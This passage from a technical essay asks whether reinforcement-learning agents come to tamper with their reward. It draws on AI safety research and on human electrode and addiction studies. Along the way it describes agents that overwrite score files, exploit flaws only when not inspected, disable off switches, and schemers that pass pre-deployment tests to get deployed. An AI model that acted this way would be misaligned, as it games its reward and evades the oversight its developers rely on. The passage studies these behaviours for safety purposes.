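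*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a different approach, called decoupled approval. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The update then changes the probability of the rated action. The rating is meant to reflect an action's long-term consequences, so the algorithm maximizes each rating on its own and ignores later ones.

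Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 0.8 and overwriting 0, but whenever the agent carries out an overwrite, the rating that arrives is 1 whatever the question was. Let *w* be the probability of overwriting. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, honest work gets 0.8 and overwriting gets 1, so training favours overwriting. If it draws the two actions independently, the average ratings are

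honest work: 0.8(1 − *w*) + *w*, and overwriting: *w*.

Honest work leads overwriting by 0.8(1 − *w*), which is positive unless the agent always overwrites. Tampering spoils some of the feedback, but it affects both actions equally, so it gives overwriting no advantage.

Uesato and colleagues prove a stronger result for tampering that adds a fixed amount to every rating given in a particular state. Such tampering doesn't change the average update, because the added amount cancels out for the same reason that a baseline does. This holds even if the supervisor doesn't recognize the tampering.

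The protection disappears if tampering can target particular questions. If an overwrite changed only the ratings given to overwriting, setting them to 1, honest work would average 0.8 and overwriting would average *w*. Training would still discourage overwriting at first, but would favour it once *w* passed 80%.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural-network agents in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled versions of policy gradient and Q-learning avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The Q-learning version needed a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and could end up tampering without it. The simulated supervisor always knew which actions were best in the long run, but a human supervisor often won't.

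In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed a later method called MONA, which also trains each action on a person's judgment of whether it is good overall. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. A coding agent trained this way would get credit for locating the score file only if the supervisor thought locating it was a good idea, even if the agent later raised its score by overwriting the file.

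### Selection among whole policies

An algorithm can also score complete policies and keep the best ones, without working out which of their actions earned the reward. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares this to consumers choosing between whole corporations. It compares methods that credit individual parts of a system to an organization that promotes people who do well and fires the incompetent.

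In the coding example, a policy that always overwrites scores 0.2 higher than an honest one. If honest work either passes or fails, the standard error of its average score over *n* episodes is 0.4/√*n*, so the difference is clear after a few dozen episodes. A policy that overwrites 1% of the time scores only 0.002 higher, and even reducing the standard error to that size takes 40,000 episodes. This kind of selection can easily detect a policy that overwrites much more often than the others, but only if the population already contains one.

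Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding such selection can change what an otherwise well-behaved learner does. They define an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

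They used population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This forms an outer loop of selection around the inner loop of ordinary learning.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best honest prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error. If the other number has variance *σ*², making it predictable removes *σ*² from the next error, so the manipulation lowers total error whenever *σ*² is above 0.25. Gradient descent doesn't account for this later reduction, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only that prediction's error.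 The outer loop compares learners by their error at the end of an interval, which includes the reduction from earlier manipulation.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. The designers want an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests, but adding population-based training could make them fail often. Q-learning also sometimes failed. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier manipulation. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

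These experiments bear directly on the objection to Gao, though they are not about wireheading in the strict sense. A developer who examined only the inner updates would correctly conclude that they never reward the manipulation, but would mispredict the outcome of training.

### When someone can block the agent's actions

Some algorithms do not converge on the highest-reward policy even with unlimited experience. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies cases where the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor overrides it.

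In the main test, the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses its choice 10% of the time. In simulation, it can complete the task for a reward of 0 or exploit a flaw for a reward of 1. In reality, the same actions give rewards of 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

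They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa, a similar method that uses the value of the next action instead of the highest value among the possible next actions. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy would choose, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one actually carried out. They also tested an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps changes that raise total reward. For each algorithm, all 100 runs produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

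| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit and gets blocked | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit and gets blocked | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Always choosing reality and completing the task would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because it updates its estimate for the action carried out. When the supervisor blocks an exploit, Q-learning attributes the −3 to the abort, and its estimate for exploiting stays at 3. The evolution strategy makes no assumption about which action caused which outcome. It found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw otherwise. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably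 preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

In a grid world where the agent could disable its own off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. But the same blindness can be harmful. In another grid world, where drinking whisky brings a small reward and makes later movements erratic, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank and the other two did not.

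These results suggest that power is not a single scale on which every algorithm eventually reaches wireheading. Suppose that whenever the coding agent tries to overwrite, a guard program substitutes a harmless command. Q-learning might keep trying to overwrite forever, whereas selection among whole policies would favour a policy that got past the guard.

### The algorithms compared

The table assumes that honest work earns 0.8, that overwriting earns 1, and that nobody blocks or punishes it.

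| Algorithm | How it can discover overwriting | What it does with the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy policy gradient | The current policy has to overwrite, or learn a related behaviour that spreads to overwriting | Makes it more probable, usually over many successes |
| Q-learning with random exploration | A random action or a record of another agent's behaviour | Can prefer it after one success |
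| Planner that predicts the stored score | Its model can predict the result before any attempt | Overwrites if it is more than 80% sure of success |
| Planner that uses its present reward function | Its model can predict the result before any attempt | Rejects it if the present function checks for working code |
| Selection among whole policies | Some policy in the population has to overwrite | Copies that policy if its lead stands out from chance |

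The two planners may know the same things about the score file. Evaluating untried actions therefore removes the commenter's obstacle to wireheading but does not determine whether the agent will wirehead. Gao's argument holds only if the algorithm can evaluate untried actions and does so by the reward they would actually bring.

### Where language-model training falls

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which belong in the first row. The grader scores outputs from the current model or a slightly older copy of it. A learned reward model could in principle rate text that the policy never wrote, but its rating of that text would not show what reward the agent would have received if it had changed the score file.

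Several common practices add further selection. One is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model produces *n* attempts and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose honest attempts score about 0.8 each and the model overwrites its score with a higher one once in a thousand attempts. With *n* = 100, the best attempt is an overwritten one about 10% of the time. If developers then train the model to imitate the selected attempts, and it does so perfectly, it will overwrite its score in about 10% of its attempts. A second round would raise this to nearly 100%. The model still has to produce the first overwrite itself, but overwriting then becomes common much faster than under the plain policy gradient.

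Developers also choose between training runs. If each run has a 5% chance of learning to overwrite, and developers keep the highest-scoring of 20 runs without checking how it earned its score, they have about a 64% chance of keeping one that overwrites. This is a form of population-based selection with people as the outer loop. Inspecting the winning model's behaviour would weaken the selection for overwriting.

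The network may also do some of what the other rows describe. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about files, tests and reward signals, so it may be able to predict what overwriting would do before ever trying it. In the discussion of Gwern's argument, one participant accepted Turner's classification of language models as model-free, while another insisted that they are model-based even before reinforcement learning. They can both be right, because the network may have learned a model of its environment even though the algorithm that trains it is model-free. Whether the policy acts on such a prediction depends on what training has taught it to pursue.

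## Path dependence and which of several equally rewarded policies wins

If two policies earn the same reward, reward alone cannot determine which one training selects. Honest work and overwriting earn the same reward only if every honest attempt passes the tests, but policies with different motives do so whenever they behave the same way in training.

In the comments on *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, Gao wrote that training will probably end at a policy that cares about memory registers if that policy is the simplest. The commenter he was answering replied that simplicity arguments generally fail to make specific predictions about neural networks, particularly in reinforcement learning. The two disagree about whether anyone can predict the result of training by comparing the finished policies, without knowing how training would reach them.

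### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe two extremes of path dependence. At the low extreme, different runs end with much the same model, and the order in which the network learns things doesn't matter. Training at this extreme often replaces early circuits (groups of units that together perform a computation) with better ones.

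When path dependence is extremely high, the result of training depends strongly on which circuits form first. These early circuits vary from run to run and last until the end of training, even if the network becomes much more capable. An early circuit can also prevent another from developing by already doing the same job.

Suppose that in some runs the coding agent first learns to program well, while in others it first learns to guess what the tests check. If path dependence is high, the two groups of runs may end with different policies that earn the same reward. If it is low, further training makes the groups converge, though not necessarily on honest work. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case in which training appears to settle on one of two features, but then a later feature destroys both, along with any safety property that came with them.

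When several policies tie on reward, a selection-level argument has to predict the winner from some ranking of the finished policies, such as their simplicity. If two runs with the same rewards end in different policies because they started differently, that prediction can be right for only one of them, so the argument requires low path dependence. A weaker argument, that training ends at one of the highest-scoring policies without specifying which, needs a weaker assumption. It supports Gao's conclusion when overwriting alone earns the most reward, but not when honest work earns as much.

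When path dependence is low, predicting which policy wins resembles Bayesian updating. Each policy has a prior probability, training eliminates those that score badly, and the survivors keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the prior halves a policy's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If a policy that cares about a register takes ten fewer bits to describe than one that cares about working code, it is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely.

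Which goal takes fewer bits to describe depends on what the network already represents. "The number at this memory address" is a short description for a network with a detailed model of the computer it runs on. A language model has probably read far more about working programs than about the memory of the machines that train it, so "working code" may be the shorter description for it.

Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about how much path dependence real training has. Hubinger (2022) had earlier analysed high and low path dependence separately in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, arguing that researchers understand the inductive biases of machine learning too poorly to tell which case applies.

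One commenter on the joint essay offered to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Another replied with the example of a small two-layer network, 500 units wide, that learns to separate two groups of points. Penalizing large weights for only the first 100 or so steps of training produced a different boundary from never penalizing them, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

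The two commenters turned out to agree that nearly all random starting points may lead to the same result even though a simple intervention can lead to another. The first commenter would not call that path dependence. Wireheading could follow this pattern, with ordinary runs nearly always ending in it and a brief intervention early in training preventing it.

A third commenter expected reinforcement learning to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety, because the policy's behaviour affects its later training data. A model trained to predict a fixed body of text has no such influence. Evidence that separately trained text predictors end up alike is therefore only weak evidence that policies trained with rewards will too.

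### Simplicity and counting arguments

The most developed arguments from inductive bias concern scheming, in which a policy performs well in training to gain power later for its own goals. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined them in a 2023 report. He took simplicity seriously partly because of evidence that a network with random weights is more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. If training has the same bias, it might favor schemers, whose goals can be very simple because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to score well in training.

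But a schemer with a simple goal does not necessarily have a simple network, because it also needs the machinery to work out that scoring well serves its goal. A policy whose goal is simply to pass tests can do without that machinery. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that simplicity arguments are usually based on the complexity of the goal alone, not the rest of the weights.

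*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Applied to scheming, the argument is that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a policy with the intended goal, because schemers can have so many different goals. One could argue for wireheading in the same way. Gao's list of what a policy might care about includes a register, an altered reward function and a misfiring transistor, and only one item on it is the outcome the designers wanted.

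Counting policies tells us little unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose a thousand policies aim at some part of the reward process and one aims at working code. If all are equally likely, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the reward process. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the policy that aims at working code as any one of the others, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of working code. The count also depends on whether we treat two nearby registers as one goal or two.

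In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the counting argument by comparing it to one about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new ones than generalize. A similar count therefore predicts that networks will nearly always overfit, but in practice they usually generalize well.

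One reply is that networks generalize partly because researchers spent years developing methods that prevent overfitting. Before those methods existed, it was reasonable to expect overfitting, and nobody yet has comparable methods for controlling an agent's motives.

Another reply distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. The strict version assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that scores well, and even some of Belrose and Pope's critics agree that this is a bad model of training. The looser, "hazy" version holds only that many kinds of scheming goal would score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability until someone finds a reason to rule it out. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and thinks experiments are the most promising source of evidence.

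The comparison with overfitting refutes the strict version of the counting argument. The hazy version is still a reason not to infer a particular motive from good behaviour in training, but it gives no usable probability of wireheading. Estimating that probability requires knowing which policies a given network is likely to reach, which may depend on the path training takes.

### Why the likelier of two tied actions pulls ahead

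For the softmax policy gradient, one can work out exactly how a tie develops. Suppose honest work and overwriting both earn 1 and failure earns 0. Let their probabilities be *h*, *w* and *f*. Each action's score *z* changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Honest work and overwriting have the same advantage, 1 − *J*, so the gap between their scores changes at the rate

d(*z*ₕ − *z*_w)/d*t* = (*h* − *w*)(1 − *J*).

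The gap is the logarithm of *h*/*w*. If honest work starts out more likely and the agent still fails sometimes, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio rises. The gap grows whenever it is above zero, so overwriting can never become as likely as honest work. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ratio always rises for any number of options, and Geodesic later found the simpler proof used here.

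Honest work's lead over overwriting eventually becomes total. As in the proof that the exact gradient always reaches the best action, let *v* = e^−*z*. An action's *v* changes at the rate −(*r* − *J*)/*Z*, which is the same for both tied actions, so the difference between their *v* stays constant. The sum of all three scores is also constant, because the advantages average out to zero, so the product of the three *v* is constant too. The probability of failure goes to 0 in the long run. With that difference and product fixed, this can happen only if the *v* of honest work goes to 0 while the *v* of overwriting levels off above 0. The ratio *h*/*w* therefore grows without limit.

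The same two constants give the probabilities at each stage. The example below starts with 3% honest work and 2% overwriting.

| Failure | Honest work | Overwriting | Ratio of honest work to overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 93.6% | 5.4% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 52 |

Swapping the starting probabilities swaps the two columns, so a difference of one attempt in a hundred determines whether the agent ends up almost always honest or almost always overwriting. Overwriting becomes rare in this run even though the algorithm never penalizes it. Its score rises throughout, but that of honest work rises faster. This shift slows as failures disappear, because the advantage of both actions approaches zero. If training stops at 1% failure, the agent still overwrites in about 1 in 18 episodes.

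Random sampling also affects which policy wins, as it does when rewards differ. In Geodesic's simulations of two equally rewarded actions with the same starting probability, outcomes varied less with larger batches and smaller steps.

The strength of the effect depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient changes each action's score at a rate equal to the action's advantage alone. With exact gradients, the gap between the scores of two equally rewarded actions stays fixed, so the agent in the table ends at 60% honest work and 40% overwriting. The starting policy still determines the outcome, but its preference does not grow. Geodesic also cautions that its exact results depend on the softmax.

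Research on language models also suggests that the starting point matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that of the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends toward those close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end much further away. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the coding example, the closest policy that never fails has the same 60–40 split. Whether training preserves the original ratio or amplifies it, it is unlikely to favour an action that the starting model strongly disfavours over others that earn the same reward.

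### When the tie is between motives

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. In its model, the agent acts on one of several patterns of thought, each with some probability, and each pattern makes certain actions more or less likely. A pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to. Two motives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore have the same effective reward, and the one that starts out more common increases its lead over the other.

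In the simulation, one pattern usually fails the task. An aligned pattern usually completes it in all situations, and a misaligned pattern usually completes it only in training. Geodesic ran the model from three starting mixtures of the two successful patterns. All three runs looked identical throughout training. In new situations, the agent behaved well only in the run where the aligned pattern started out more common than the misaligned one.

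Exactly equal reward is a strong assumption. A coding agent that works honestly only to please the grader might occasionally see a chance to overwrite its score, misjudge it and lose reward. Geodesic suggests that such mistakes might shift influence toward the honest motive, even if that motive started out much rarer. But if the agent judges its chances well, the small difference in reward favours the motive to please the grader.

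Barzdukas and colleagues show in real language models that reward in one set of situations can select a policy that behaves very differently in another. They first fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Both received the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, A and B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

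They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to 0% on those labelled B, though the questions were the same. Training on label B instead selected Bob, with the opposite result. Similar patterns appeared in other models, and when the characters differed in reasoning language instead of name.

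Only Alice earned reward under label A, so Alice and Bob were not equally rewarded in training. The experiment shows that reward can select a whole character, including behaviour that never came up in training. Suppose a coding agent begins as a mixture of two characters, one that always works honestly and one that overwrites its score whenever it can. If developers train the agent only on tasks with a locked score file, both characters earn the same reward, and the agent's later behaviour depends on which character made up more of the initial mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues built their mixtures deliberately and do not expect natural failures to resemble them closely.

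The reasoning behind an honest answer can have a similar effect. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to exploit its tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the honest ones with the instruction removed. The trained model exploited tests more often than before. The reasoning that accompanied the honest answers discussed exploits more than usual, and training reinforced that reasoning too.

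### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris ask more generally which motives training would favour. They treat an AI's decisions as the result of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to select it. To judge how well a motive does this, they draw a causal graph from the AI's actions, through test results and reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment.

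Three very different kinds of motive can do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that directly causes selection. Reward-seekers belong here, since reward determines which patterns training strengthens.
- A schemer wants something that being selected would help it achieve, such as long-term power.
- A patchwork of narrower drives has no single aim. The agent might want to pass tests in coding tasks and to please the reward model in conversations, with each drive fitted to the situations where it pays.

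If the reward is flawed, the motives the developers intended earn somewhat less reward than these, because disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more. Mallen and Shlegeris think the intended motives could still be selected, because they expect no training run to optimize behaviour completely. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

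In one of their examples, an agent wants the reward number in its log files to be high. If it edits the logs while the algorithm reads the reward from somewhere else, training does not strengthen this desire. If it cannot edit the logs and passes the tests instead, it raises both the logged number and the reward that the algorithm reads, so training strengthens a desire to tamper that the agent has never acted on. In the coding example, the algorithm reads the file that the agent can overwrite, so overwriting the file and passing the tests both earn reward.

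Mallen and Shlegeris use inductive biases, which they call implicit priors, to decide among motives that do equally well. These biases favour different motives. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive can cover every situation. The counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers. Speed favours the patchwork, because an agent with a ready-made habit doesn't have to work out what would earn reward. A schemer that has spent all of training pursuing reward might lose its unused long-term goal and become a reward-seeker. The developers' intended motives may be favoured because they are prominent in the text the model learned from.

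Testing a model before deployment adds another round of selection. For example, developers might credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then retrain it, but a schemer that wants to be deployed would refuse. Tests like this can therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving competent schemers.

Mallen and Shlegeris concede that strong path dependence would make their model much less useful. In their example, an AI tries an exploit early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work. Because each update depends on the patterns already present, their model's graph would have to cover the whole history of training instead of one typical episode.

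### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A patchwork of narrow drives has a weakness in unfamiliar tasks, where no drive yet fits. If an agent already knows what would earn reward there, a general motive to seek reward helps at once. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides the agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If *p* is the probability of such reasoning, the average reward is

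*J* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*,

where *s* is the average reward with the reasoning and *l* the average reward without it. The essay calls *s* the reward-seeking skill and *l* the local skill, since habits learned in one environment may not help in another. The skill gap is *s* − *l*.

All three quantities change during training. The gradient raises the log-odds of *p* at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*), so reward-seeking becomes more common only while *s* exceeds *l*. Each skill also improves with use. Since *p* starts very small, the agent mostly practises its local skill, and the gap between *s* and *l* may close before reward-seeking becomes common. The result also depends on learnability, which is how fast a skill improves with practice, and transfer, which is how much progress in one environment carries over to others.

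In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a positive skill gap and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts level but improves fast enough with practice to pull ahead. Otherwise the local skill catches up, both approaches earn nearly the same reward, and *p* stays roughly where it is.

More environments change this if reasoning about reward transfers well and local skills do not. A simplified calculation shows why. While *p* is small, it changes at the rate *p*²(*s* − *l*), so 1/*p* falls at the rate *s* − *l*. Let *G* be the total amount by which 1/*p* falls in one environment before the gap closes. With *n* environments and full transfer, all of them push on the same tendency to reason about reward, while the agent still has to learn each local skill separately. The total fall is then *nG*, and reward-seeking takes over if

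*nG* > 1/*p*₀,

where *p*₀ is its starting probability. If *G* = 10 and reward-seeking starts in one attempt in a thousand, it needs about 100 environments. If it starts in one in ten thousand, it needs about 1,000. With only 50 environments and a starting probability of one in a thousand, it merely doubles to one in 500 before the pressure disappears.

*Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity. In its simulations, the critical diversity rose as the starting probability fell, and the relation was nearly linear on a log-log plot. The trend persisted when environments differed in their starting skills, learnability and similarity to one another, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

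The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not, that transfer from different environments is additive, and that both approaches can eventually reach full reward. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it. This is unrealistic, since a reward-seeking programmer still has to program, but relaxing the assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn. Nobody had tested the model's predictions on language models when the essay appeared. The essay proposes doing so by measuring the skill gap and transfer in small models before training them on more and less varied tasks.

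One reader pointed out that the model leaves out the resources that reasoning about reward would use. If such reasoning only works by drawing on the local skill, improving that skill directly might work better. But if one general skill replaces thousands of narrow ones, the saving in resources becomes a reason to expect reward-seeking. The same reader noted that reward-seeking is not the only ability that helps in many environments. Arithmetic does too, and so would carefully working out what the user wants.

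A reward-seeking agent can plan to maximize what the reward function measures without treating that function as something it could change. An agent can also start wireheading by accident and repeat it without planning. *Physics of RL* does not separate these cases. Its reward-seeker might be thinking about what the grader will score highly, what will update its weights or what number a memory location holds, and it might behave exactly as the developers intended. The paper's model therefore gives a reason to expect reward-seeking from varied training, but reward-seeking leads to wireheading only if the agent also sees an opportunity to tamper and expects tampering to increase its reward.

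### Whether thoughts about reward come too late

Turner argued in 2022 that agents are unlikely to become reward-seekers, partly because of the order in which they learn. Reward-seeking would probably have to appear early in training to become an agent's main goal, but at that stage the agent does not know that reward exists. By the time it finds out, it already has other goals. People similarly come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

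This argument depends on high path dependence, since it assumes that early goals survive and leave little reward for later ones to add. The policy gradient gives it some support. Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 for success and has learned to succeed honestly in 99% of episodes, failing in the rest. Its average reward is 0.99, so a new motive that always succeeds has an advantage of only 0.01. Had the same motive appeared when the agent succeeded in 5% of episodes, its advantage would have been 0.95. A new motive that earns more than the established behaviour can still take over eventually, though this may take a very long time if the agent rarely acts on it.

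Turner has since withdrawn the argument as it applies to language models, because their pretraining text has already taught them about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the first episode, if they help. Turner attributes the mistake to his limited understanding of language models at the time. He had mostly imagined a robot learning from scratch, although he noted in the 2022 essay that starting from a pretrained model would change the agent's initial computations in a way he had not analysed.

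He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a model may learn the stereotype that clever AIs try to get reward, and act it out once it regards itself as a clever AI. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that reliably tampers with its reward signal at the expense of the task, unless someone deliberately encourages this.

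The timing argument still applies to agents that start with random weights and learn only from their own experience. A language model, however, can seek reward from the first episode. The text that taught it about reward also taught it what users want and what working code is, so motives built on those ideas can be present from the first episode too. Where they earn as much as reward-seeking does, the equal-reward result favours whichever motive the model acts on more often before reinforcement learning starts.

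## Whether a policy can avoid the experiences that would change it

A policy that already has aims when reinforcement learning starts, and knows how training works, may have a reason to protect those aims. It can foresee that an experience would give it new aims, judge that outcome by its present aims, and avoid the experience. The commenter's objection to Gao is strongest for a clever policy of this kind, because its choices affect which experiences the algorithm can learn from.

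This goes further than Turner's point in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trash-collecting robot has no reason to press its reward button. If the robot wants to keep collecting trash and expects one press to turn it into a button-presser, it has a reason to avoid the button.

Suppose the coding agent wants to produce working programs and has 1,000 episodes left. If it overwrites its score in one episode, it will produce 0.8 fewer programs on average but gain extra computing time worth two programs. Ignoring any effect on its later behaviour, it gains 1.2 programs. But suppose the update has probability *k* of starting a habit that makes the agent overwrite its score in all 999 remaining episodes. The expected loss from the habit is *k* × 0.8 × 999, or about 799*k* programs, so the agent should refuse to overwrite its score if *k* is above 0.15%.

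This reasoning works only if the agent cares about programs beyond the current episode and recognizes the danger in advance. An agent that cares only about its current task loses nothing when training changes its later behaviour.

### Two lessons from the human case

Gao and the commenter agree that the same factors determine whether humans and reinforcement-learning agents wirehead, but disagree about why people who know about brain electrodes still decline them.

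Gao argues that the brain's reward circuitry (the algorithm) cannot plan, so the rest of the brain (the policy) can keep rewards out of the circuitry's reach. In his account, addiction happens when the rest of the brain fails to predict how an experience will change it.

The commenter thinks the strength of the policy matters more. People judge the electrode by what they already value, and even a stronger algorithm would have to learn from what they choose to do.

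The two explanations differ on what would happen if the algorithm became much stronger while the policy stayed clever. Evidence from humans cannot settle this, because nobody has reward circuitry that plans, but it can show how behaviour changes after a first exposure and how well foresight protects people before and after it.

### Rats and patients with electrodes

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported the original experiments on rats. The first animal to show the effect did not initially seek out the stimulation. In a 1956 article excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that an experimenter gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a box. The animal kept returning to that corner, and the next day it seemed even more interested.

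In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats could send electric current to their own brains by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal delivered no current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered current to a rewarding area, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With the electrode in one of the most effective places, a rat began searching the box eagerly after its first shock, and after the second or third it pressed once or twice a second.

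Afterwards, rats would cross a painful electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured stronger shocks for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. The popular picture of a rat that never stops pressing fits only some electrode positions. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times when it had access to the pedal for one hour a day, and no more than that when it had access all day.

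Rats in a maze also learned to seek the current before receiving any that day. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. These experiments show how quickly reward can change behaviour once an animal has come across it. They do not test foresight, because the rats could not have known what the pedal would do before first pressing it.

People can know that an experience will change them, but they do not always find out in time to avoid it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), quoted at length in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She often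 tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

Before the operation, she accepted the electrode for a reason unrelated to pleasure, so she had no temptation to resist. Afterwards, she understood the danger and tried to put the reward out of reach, as Gao says people do, but the stimulation had already changed what she wanted, and her attempts failed. This is a single case, which doctors published because it was unusual.

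A milder case appears in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While adjusting the device, his neurologist tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At 4 volts the man rated his happiness 10 out of 10. At 5 he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose. They agreed on 3 volts, but the next day the man asked for more, and the neurologist refused. The man's preference had changed overnight, but the setting stayed at 3 because the neurologist controlled the device.

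### How often drug use leads to dependence

Addictive drugs provide much larger samples. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine*, used a national survey to estimate how many people who try a drug become dependent on it. Drug Policy Facts quotes their results:

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
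|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent. Some participants in the wireheading debate say that anyone who tries an addictive drug will want it again, which is too strong as a claim about dependence. In how easily they become dependent, people are more like a policy-gradient algorithm that needs many successes before a rare action becomes a habit than like the rats with the best-placed electrodes.

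The nicotine figures are stronger evidence against the view that a clever policy can protect itself. Fewer than a quarter of the users who eventually become dependent do so within ten years of starting, so the rest had at least a decade to see what was happening and stop.

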